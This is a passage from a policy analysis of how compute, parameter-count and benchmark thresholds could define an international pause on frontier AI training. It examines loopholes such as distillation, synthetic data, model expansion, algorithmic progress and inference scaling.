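Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the first company's version was below it, and the second company apparently doesn't become responsible for the new version because it added only 22% of the original compute. So neither company has the extra duties unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk. New York's text may leave a similar gap, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet its threshold.

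A pause would have to treat whoever crossed the limit as in violation, however small their share of the compute. Every developer would then have to pass on a reliable record of the compute used so far. An exemption like the 15% rule could protect people who make minor changes, but the treaty would have to measure the 15% from the first training run, not from the latest version. Otherwise, five companies could each add 14% to the previous version and together almost double the compute.

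### Should generated data count?

Now suppose the developer trains its model in a single run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but first uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to run another model that generates the training data. The developer has broken the limit only if the data generation counts, which would bring the total to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The argument for counting the computation used to generate data is that the developer made the data to get a better model. If a treaty ignored this computation, the developer could use less for training and more for improving the data, and the limit would restrain it less and less. Pistillo and Villalobos do not discuss synthetic data, but the Commission counts the computation used to generate it when the data is private. The Commission also counts the computation for data that the developer throws away. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the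 best 10 has to count the computation for all 100. This rule could decide whether the developer in our case breaks the limit. If it kept a tenth of its generated data and counted only that tenth, it would add 5 × 10^22 instead of 5 × 10^23, and its total of 9.5 × 10^23 would be legal.

Several models may learn from the same data, so adding the full 5 × 10^23 to each would count the same work several times. That is reasonable if the limit applies to what goes into each model, but it would overstate a developer's total computing. Nobody can tell how much computation went into the machine-written text on the public internet, either, which is roughly why the Commission excludes public synthetic data.

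Under a pause, that exclusion would give the developer an incentive to publish its generated data. It could then leave out the 5 × 10^23 and stay under the limit with the same model, while its competitors would get the data too. A better rule would exclude public data only if the developer had no part in generating it. Under that rule the 5 × 10^23 should count, since otherwise a developer could exceed the limit by splitting one project into two budgets.

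### Abandoned runs

Training often goes wrong, and a developer may use 4 × 10^23 FLOP on a run, find a mistake in the data, delete the result and start again with a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission leaves out computation that helps only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data, so the deleted run would probably not count. Excluding it makes sense for a measure of the final model's capability, because none of the deleted training is in that model.

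The exclusion is harder to apply if the developer trains three complete models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and keeps the best. Only one run's compute went into training the final model, but the developer chose it from three, much as it would choose the best 10 samples from 100. The Commission counts the compute used to generate rejected samples, but its guidelines don't settle whether to count the compute used to train rejected models. Picking the best of three similar runs probably adds far less capability than training one model three times as long, so counting all three runs would exaggerate the danger.

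Treaty drafters could leave abandoned runs out of the compute count unless the developer reuses their parameters or any data they produced. They should still forbid any single run above the limit, finished or not. Otherwise a developer could train a model past 10^24 FLOP, keep it for its own use and call the run abandoned. Pistillo and Villalobos propose no treaty wording to deal with abandoned runs.

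### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. The student can be much more capable than its own training compute suggests. The Commission counts the computation used to generate the teacher's private outputs, under its rule on synthetic data, but not the computation used to train the teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could exploit such an exclusion by training a teacher above the threshold, never putting it on the market, and selling a student that is below the threshold. They propose that regulators either cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold or lower the threshold about tenfold for models made this way. For the EU, the lower threshold would be 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25.

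The evidence for the factor of ten is mixed. One distilled model, MiniMA, needed only a fiftieth of the compute, but in another experiment the best distilled models saved 60%, which is a factor of 2.5. Some of the other examples compare model sizes rather than training compute. The evidence also includes two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a student learns from a trained system and can surpass it. One experiment matched the performance of ordinary training in about a tenth of the steps. In reincarnation, developers reuse earlier systems to train new ones faster. This saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the old system, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to beat it. Ten is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

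How much distillation helps also depends on whether the developer already has a teacher model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a large experimental study, found that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, when a teacher already exists or will be used to train many students. It also found that ordinary training is generally better if the developer has to train a teacher for just one student. A developer that had to count the teacher's training compute would therefore usually gain little from distilling a single model.

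A pause on training would close part of this loophole without any special rule, because training the hidden teacher would itself violate the pause. The EU's rules allow the hidden teacher because their main duties concern models on the market. Teachers trained before the pause are a bigger problem. Dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP already existed by mid-2025, so developers would start the pause with teachers available, which is when distillation works best.

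Adding a teacher's full training compute to each student's would be too strict, because a tiny phone model trained with 10^21 FLOP on the outputs of a 10^26 FLOP model would count as a frontier system. A rule that covers every student of a large teacher has the same drawback, which is tolerable if the rule only requires a report but not if it bans the model. A lower limit for distilled models seems more sensible. A tenfold reduction would lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, the figure MIRI chose for post-training existing models. Inspectors would still have to find out whether a model had learned from a teacher, and the public text in its training data may include some of that teacher's outputs by accident.

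### Enlarging an existing model

Developers can also add new parameters to a trained model and continue training, a technique called model expansion. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos found that model expansion reduced training compute by 20% to 76% in earlier experiments, depending on the method.

If a developer trains a small model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and uses another 6 × 10^23 to enlarge it, the total of 1.2 × 10^24 violates a cumulative limit but not a limit on each run. If the two stages use only 4 × 10^23 each, the total of 8 × 10^23 is legal even under the cumulative limit. But if enlarging the model saves half the compute, the result may be as capable as a model trained from scratch with 1.6 × 10^24.

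Pistillo and Villalobos would deal with this by lowering the threshold for expanded models, from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or to 2 × 10^24 if regulators want to allow for the largest savings. Halving the treaty's limit of 10^24 for expanded models would make the second example illegal. However, the limit would then apply to an estimate of the compute an older method would have needed to train the model. Better data and better algorithms also save compute, so a treaty that corrected only for expansion would treat equally capable models differently.

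## Why a fixed compute limit weakens over time

Model expansion is only one way to get more out of the same compute. Developers also keep finding better model designs, cleaner training data and better training settings. Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress and measure it by how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP to reach today will take C / g^t FLOP after t years. A fixed compute limit therefore allows more capable models over time, even if every developer obeys it.

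### How fast the requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to predict the text equally well halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 3 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly factor of about 5.3 to 1.8.

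A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and placed 179 models on it. To separate better methods from more compute, they assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave them k, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same training methods. The average was 0.168. They then found that b had risen by about 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year.

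The 2024 study covers only how well models predict text, while the 2025 study uses benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements in post-training. This may explain part of the difference. The figure of 6 is also very uncertain, since estimates from the three Llama families range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The choice between 3 and 6 makes a large difference after a few years. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the required compute would fall as follows.

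| Yearly reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the faster rate, a developer could build the same model within MIRI's limit of 10^24 in three years.

A compute cap would still slow progress. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on the 2025 scale, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, the gain would be about 0.3 units a year, though it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Using the central estimate of 0.3, a cap that everyone obeyed would have cut yearly progress by a little less than half.

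It might remove more than that, because both studies covered a period when developers were also using more compute every year, and some improvements pay off only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

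In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. An earlier estimate put total efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scales.

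Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slow progress at small scales. They trained models on the public datasets and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 over the period, and better models improved it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

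So a low cap may weaken more slowly, as well as slowing the development of models. But 10^19 FLOP is a hundred-thousandth of the lowest ban threshold in the proposals compared earlier, and the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had fewer than 30 million parameters. Nobody has measured how fast the cap would weaken if developers were held at 10^24 FLOP.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The clearest evidence that a fixed compute limit weakens over time comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less compute.

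Outsiders had expected bigger training runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be "much bigger". Those later models may well have been much bigger, but most of the 2026 models still stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

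Anthropic's figures include post-training, according to a clarification from the company. Anthropic also had the money for larger runs. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You put its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Training Compute Thresholds* prices a run of 10^26 at about $70 million, so that sum would pay for roughly 140 such runs, although it presumably also covers serving customers. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and a limit on the size of a single run does not restrict most of that spending.

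Avoiding regulation is also an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic wants a lower threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a 10^26 rule alone could miss some very capable models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

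Two of the proposals compared earlier ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP, so neither would have stopped any of these models, which would be more serious than a gap in reporting. Kaplan also expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. If that's right, a ban at 10^26 FLOP might never restrict the companies it was written for.

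In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN soon called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The example was Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the planners thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and that the pause could not last as long.

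Vladimir Nesov was less alarmed. The word "most" means that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, so repeating it would still take about 10^26. If so, a ban at 10^24 would still be set a hundred times below the compute needed. The guess could easily be wrong, but the disclosure weakens a limit of 10^26 much more than one of 10^24.

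### Spending more after training

A developer can also leave training compute alone and spend more on running the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites evidence that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. Ord's rule of thumb amounts to

effective compute ≈ pretraining compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

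For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the normal inference compute, the formula gives an equivalent training compute of 10^24 × 10^2.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord's example rounds this up to 10^27. The model would comply with every ban in the earlier comparison but perform like one that most of them forbid.

Ord mentions some limits to what extra inference can do. Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, and a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Extra inference helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. But plateaus have been rising. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. And a developer can reserve the extra inference for a few important problems.

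Ord objects to the obvious remedy, adding inference compute to the threshold, because the limit would then also depend on how somebody uses a model, whereas current thresholds apply to the model itself. A model that is legal when it answers quickly would become illegal if it were run for longer on each answer.

A regulator would also have to know how much compute a model uses on each task, which would be hard to measure. The 20-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples uses about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. Ten thousand times that is 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which is still tiny compared with any training threshold. A single H100 could perform it in a little over an hour at full speed. A model's total inference compute wouldn't show how much it uses per task, because a popular chatbot will have a huge total from millions of easy questions. Ord points out that developers can also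 spread this work across many data centers.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell, but Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate if a state with advanced capabilities is running the model and wants to defeat the controls, which is the most important case for a treaty between rival states.

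Ord suggests a two-tier rule as a possible fix. It would cover any model above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose post-training lets it benefit from a lot of inference. Regulators could then examine the model without tracking every use of it. Ord concedes that this rule would be more complicated and have fewer clear cutoffs.

By Ord's own formula, a hundredfold gap between the tiers compensates for about 700 times as much inference, well short of 10,000. The lower tier would also probably cover most serious general-purpose models, since so many recent models reason at length before they reply. A single limit at 10^24 would then be simpler.

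### Restricting algorithm research

States could try to stop the compute needed to reach a given capability from falling. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would restrict some AI research as well as training. That approach assumes that regulators can recognize the relevant research and that researchers cannot easily do it on a small scale.

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, has tested the second assumption. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute went into developing each. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, which gives regulators something to restrict. But Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would be enough. A state would also have to police ideas, papers and small experiments, many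 of them in universities.

Recognizing the research may be even harder. In the experiments by Patel and Han, better data contributed more than three times as much as better models did, so a ban on new model designs would miss the gains from data. Banning better data would mean regulating how people collect and filter text, which looks much like ordinary work on search engines or digital libraries. The balance may be different in large runs, where Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the historical gains to the transformer and to better choices of model size and data. The transformer is already public, and a research ban can't remove that knowledge.

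AI systems also do some of this research now. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the independent evaluator METR. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half after accounting for growth in research compute, and therefore favors restricting that compute. By either estimate, a ban covering only human researchers would leave out a growing part of the work.

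### Lowering the limit on a schedule

If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling by a factor of g each year, a treaty could divide its threshold by g each year and, in principle, hold the permitted capability constant.

Choosing g is difficult. Suppose the limit starts at 10^24 FLOP and drops sixfold a year, reaching 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP after three years. If progress had actually been threefold a year, the limit would by then be eight times stricter than necessary. If the treaty had assumed threefold progress and the true rate was sixfold, the limit would be eight times too loose. The rate may also change as the limit falls, because progress seems to be slower at small scales, so a constant schedule could become stricter than intended.

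AI companies hold much of the best evidence about how fast a fixed compute limit weakens. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might speed up other developers. Treaty negotiators would need such evidence to set a schedule for lowering the limit, and companies would have a good reason to withhold it as well as an interest in the outcome.

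A falling limit also affects more and more people. A limit of 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP would be below the level at which MIRI's draft requires any permission, and a cluster of 16 H100s could do that much training in a few days. States would have to inspect much smaller facilities or accept that they couldn't enforce the limit. Established developers would keep the models they had trained under earlier, higher limits, while newcomers would have to work under the current one.

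Even a single reduction is controversial. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP, arguing that smaller developers would struggle with costs that large laboratories could easily absorb (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The article added that the threshold was about a hundred times below the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure a few days later undercut that comparison, but the concern about small developers remains. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover about twice as many models by the end of 2028 as one of 10^26.

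That might even be a reason to raise a reporting law's threshold over time, so that the law keeps applying only to the leading models. But a pause has to lower its limit, because a capability that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when developers can reach it with less compute.

### Accepting a limit that only buys time

Defenders of a fixed limit can concede all this and reply that a delay is worth having. How long a delay depends on the gap between the limit and the compute that a dangerous model would take today. If that model would take D FLOP and the limit is L, the limit lasts log(D/L) / log(g) years. For a ban at 10^24:

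| Compute a dangerous model would take today | Delay at 3× a year | Delay at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

These delays would be longer if the pause slowed research, and shorter if AI sped it up. Extra inference could also shorten them a lot. By Ord's formula, a 10,000-fold increase in inference equals more than three and a half years of progress at the faster rate, at least on tasks where the model's performance doesn't plateau.

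Enforcement gets harder before the delay runs out. Ten thousand H100s at full speed need about four months to perform 10^26 operations. After two years of sixfold annual progress in algorithms, a thousand of them could train an equally capable model in about a month, and a facility of that size is much harder to detect. Cheaper chips would add to the problem. The think tank CNAS estimated that, if trends at the time continued, better algorithms and hardware would together cut the cost of training a model of a given capability by a factor of about 1,000 in five years.

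A four-year delay could be very useful to safety researchers, or to governments building a better system of oversight. But nobody knows D, the amount of compute a dangerous model would take today. If it is only 10^25 FLOP, the ban would last between 15 months and about two years. MIRI expected its agreement to take one or two years to come into effect.

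## Parameter count

A parameter limit is easier to check than a compute limit. Anyone with a copy of the finished model can count its parameters, but to check compute, inspectors have to reconstruct how the developer trained it. Size also used to be a good guide to ability, so lawmakers could expect a limit on parameters to limit ability too.

### Parameter counts in law

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had "at least tens of billions of parameters" and met several other conditions. For example, the model had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or be easy to modify so that it would. A model with five billion parameters was therefore outside the definition, however dangerous it was. PauseAI's rule, by contrast, covers a model that exceeds any one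 of its limits. The order also didn't specify whether "tens of billions" starts at ten billion or twenty.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that definition lapsed with the rest of the order on January 20, 2025, and a new order in 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models".

The European Union uses a much lower figure for a different purpose. Under recital 98 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory text, a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The European Commission applies the recital through the criterion of 10^23 FLOP described earlier. It prefers compute because compute combines parameter count and the amount of training data in a single number. It chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much to train a billion-parameter model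 on a lot of data.

The Commission's examples show that this conversion is loose. Training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while training one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23, which is above it. The smaller model needed more compute because it was trained on about eleven times as much text.

### Total and active parameters

In a "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The total parameter count includes all the experts, while the active count includes only those the router picks, plus the parts of the model that process every token.

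A model's total parameter count can be much larger than the number of parameters it uses for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. About 104 billion parameters are active for each token, less than 4% of the total.

Training compute depends on the active parameter count, so a model can exceed a limit on total parameters but not a limit on compute, or the reverse. Moonshot's earlier model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is dense, meaning that all its parameters are active. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The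 table applies the 6ND formula to both and adds two models from 2026, Kimi K3 and A.X K2. A.X K2 is a Korean model unrelated to Kimi, and its figures come from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^12 parameters? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
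| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes, slightly | No |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Not published | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

A limit of 10^12 parameters would ban Kimi K2 and allow Llama, although Llama took almost thirteen times as much compute to train. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would have the opposite effect. PauseAI uses both limits, so its proposal would ban both models, as would MIRI's lower compute limit of 10^24 FLOP. If negotiators adopted only one of PauseAI's limits, they would be choosing which model to ban, but they could not tell from parameter count or training compute which one is more dangerous.

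Kimi K3 far exceeds the parameter limit, but nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether it exceeds the compute limit. Moonshot has not disclosed the number of training tokens or the chip-hours, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens again, the formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under 10^25, while 17 trillion tokens would put the total just over it.

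Counting active parameters instead would bring the two tests closer together, but it would make the limit very lenient. All three mixture-of-experts models in the table have fewer active parameters than Llama, and a developer could keep adding experts without raising the active count much. The total count also seems to be a better guide to what a model knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts and found that, among mixture-of-experts models, the total count explained 67% of the variation in scores and the active count 41%.

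Counting total parameters has a drawback too, because it discourages mixture-of-experts designs without discouraging large training runs. A limit of 10^12 would allow a dense model with 900 billion parameters. Training that model on as much text as Kimi K2 would take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, 28 times K2's compute.

Even the total parameter count needs a definition, because researchers don't always include the tables of parameters that convert tokens into numbers and back again. *KITE* (2026) lists one model at 46.7 billion parameters with these tables and 46.1 billion without them. A treaty could settle this in a sentence, and a difference of about 1% matters only for models very close to the limit.

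### Getting more from a smaller model

The simplest way to stay under a parameter limit is to train a small model on more data. Meta did this with its smaller Llama models because small models are cheaper to run. It trained them well past the point where a larger model would have made better use of the same training compute, and it used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve them. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 83.6% on MMLU, slightly above the 82.6% scored by Nemotron 4, which has 340 billion parameters.

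Other developers have used far more training data per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, which Meta considered close to the best balance for its compute budget. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on more than 21,000 tokens per parameter, based on the figures in *UberWeb* (2026). A larger model in the same family, Qwen3-8B, took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as much as A.X K2, which has 86 times as many parameters.

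Extra data can't make up for a small size indefinitely, though. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, describe a model's prediction error as

L = a / N^α + b / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If a treaty caps N, more data shrinks only the second term, and the error cannot fall below a / N^α. A parameter limit therefore does restrain developers who keep using the same methods. Better methods change the constants, and the limit then restrains them less.

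A treaty could also limit the size of the model file in bytes, but developers can shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an October 2026 update of K3, takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A limit of 2 terabytes would forbid the first file and allow the second, though both contain the same 2.8 trillion parameters. Lower precision may make the model less capable, but developers can reduce this loss by training with the lower precision in mind. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* reports that Moonshot fine-tuned one version of Kimi K2 at 4 bits. A limit on the number of parameters avoids this problem, as does the Commission's compute rule, which counts every operation equally at any precision.

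A parameter limit is harder to apply to several models used together. Suppose a company trains ten models with 200 billion parameters each, one for programming, one for biology and so on, and writes a program that sends each request to the right one. Together they have two trillion parameters, but each model is far below a limit of one trillion. Biden's order defined an AI model as a component and an AI system as something that can be any software that uses AI. Its parameter count applied only to models. Heim and Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that there is no common distinction between the two.

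Mixture-of-experts models make the line look even more arbitrary. Kimi K3 also sends each piece of work to a few specialized parts, but Moonshot trained those parts together, so they count as one model. If a treaty added up the parameters of all the models that work together in a product, a small assistant that sometimes calls another company's large model would exceed the limit, although its developer had trained nothing large. Adding up the parts would also miss developers who average the parameters of several trained models to make a single model of the same size. The Commission requires developers to count the compute used to train all the models they combined, but the parameter count of an averaged model doesn't show that it was made from several.

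### Capability per parameter

Models that fit under a fixed parameter limit also become more capable over time, by one estimate faster than models under a fixed compute limit. Xiao and colleagues tracked this with a measure they call capability density. They trained a series of small reference models, the largest with about 800 million parameters, and used them together with published models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with size. A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. If a model with 2 billion parameters performs like a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3.

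"Densing Law of LLMs" measured the capability density of 29 openly available base models, meaning their performance relative to their parameter count, using five benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral-7B, which was about four months older and almost three times as large.

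If this rate continued, the size needed for a given score would fall by a factor of about 12 a year, compared with the estimates of 3 to 6 for training compute. After two years, a model with 7 billion parameters could match one that had needed 10^12. But the two rates measure different things, because the reference models in the density calculation have a fixed training set of a trillion tokens. A developer that trains a small model on 15 trillion tokens raises its density even without better methods, so some of the apparent progress is just extra training, which a compute limit would count. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on which benchmarks and reference models they use.

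Newer models also show that capability doesn't depend only on parameter count. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model from another developer with 375 billion parameters and compares it with four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that have between 428 and 975 billion. The smaller model came first on two benchmarks and second on eight more. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3, so a parameter limit could not have distinguished between them. Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning, and it scored 5.1% above the average model on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, up from 0.9% for K3.

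Li disputes that all kinds of ability are becoming more compact. Reasoning and following instructions are general skills, and better training can fit more of them into fewer parameters. Isolated facts, such as the year a student contest began, can't be worked out from anything else, so a model has to store each one. Earlier research suggests that a model can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

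To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Across 100 openly available models with known release dates, accuracy at a given model size rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts about 1.3 points a month.

So a parameter limit might restrict models' memorized knowledge for a long time while restricting their reasoning less every few months. How useful that is depends on the danger. Someone building a biological weapon may need obscure details that a small model hasn't stored, but planning a cyberattack probably depends more on reasoning. And a small model with a search engine can look up many of the facts it lacks.

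### Checking the count and running the model

Parameter count is still the easiest of the usual measures to verify. Once Moonshot published Kimi K3, outsiders could read its total and active parameter counts from its files. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) used both counts in an analysis of model designs soon after the release. Outsiders could not read the training compute from the files, because the finished parameters contain no record of how many operations were used to train them. An inspector checking the size of an unpublished model would need access to its files, but not to the training data or months of chip records.

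Without a model's weight files, its parameter count is much less certain, and the leading closed developers do not disclose it. Analysts can estimate it from the model's price and speed, with an error of at least a factor of two, or from its knowledge of obscure facts, as Li does. Li's 90% range runs from about a third of the central estimate to about three times it. For a central estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters, that would be 500 billion to 4.5 trillion, which is too wide to show whether the model exceeds a limit of 10^12.

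The parameter count also determines what hardware a model needs, since all the parameters normally have to be in memory even if only a few are active. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi K3 takes about 70 of these chips at 16 bits per parameter and 18 at 4 bits, before allowing for working memory. MIRI's draft would allow clusters of at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so K3 would be slightly too large for one even at 4 bits.

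A model at PauseAI's limit of 10^12 parameters would need only about seven H100s to run at 4 bits per parameter, so every model that complied with the limit could run on hardware that MIRI would leave unmonitored. If the limit also led developers to make smaller models more capable, those models would be easier to copy and to run without regulators noticing than the larger models it prevented.

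## Benchmark scores as a trigger

A benchmark score measures what a model can do, which is much closer to what a pause is supposed to limit than parameter counts or compute totals, which describe how a developer built the model. If a treaty banned any model that scored above a certain level, the ban would apply whether the developer had reached that level with a huge training run, a stronger teacher model or cleaner data. Large but weak models would remain legal. A score limit would close many of the loopholes in the other limits, but it would take effect late and rely on tests that developers would have a reason to do badly on.

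### Testing comes after training

Because a model must be trained before it can be tested, a developer that finds its model above the limit has already built what the pause forbids, and someone could misuse or steal it. Testing unfinished versions would give some warning, but training would continue during each test unless the treaty required it to stop. The evaluator METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

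*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when one company discovers dangerous capabilities in a model, the others pause too. Because this discovery comes late, the pause covers more than training. The developer also keeps the model off the market and contains it, for example by disconnecting it from outside networks. It restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research. Before anyone resumes, the model may have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

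The scheme has four versions, in which developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same outside auditor, or obey a law. *Coordinated Pausing* describes the shared auditor as particularly promising, as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept.

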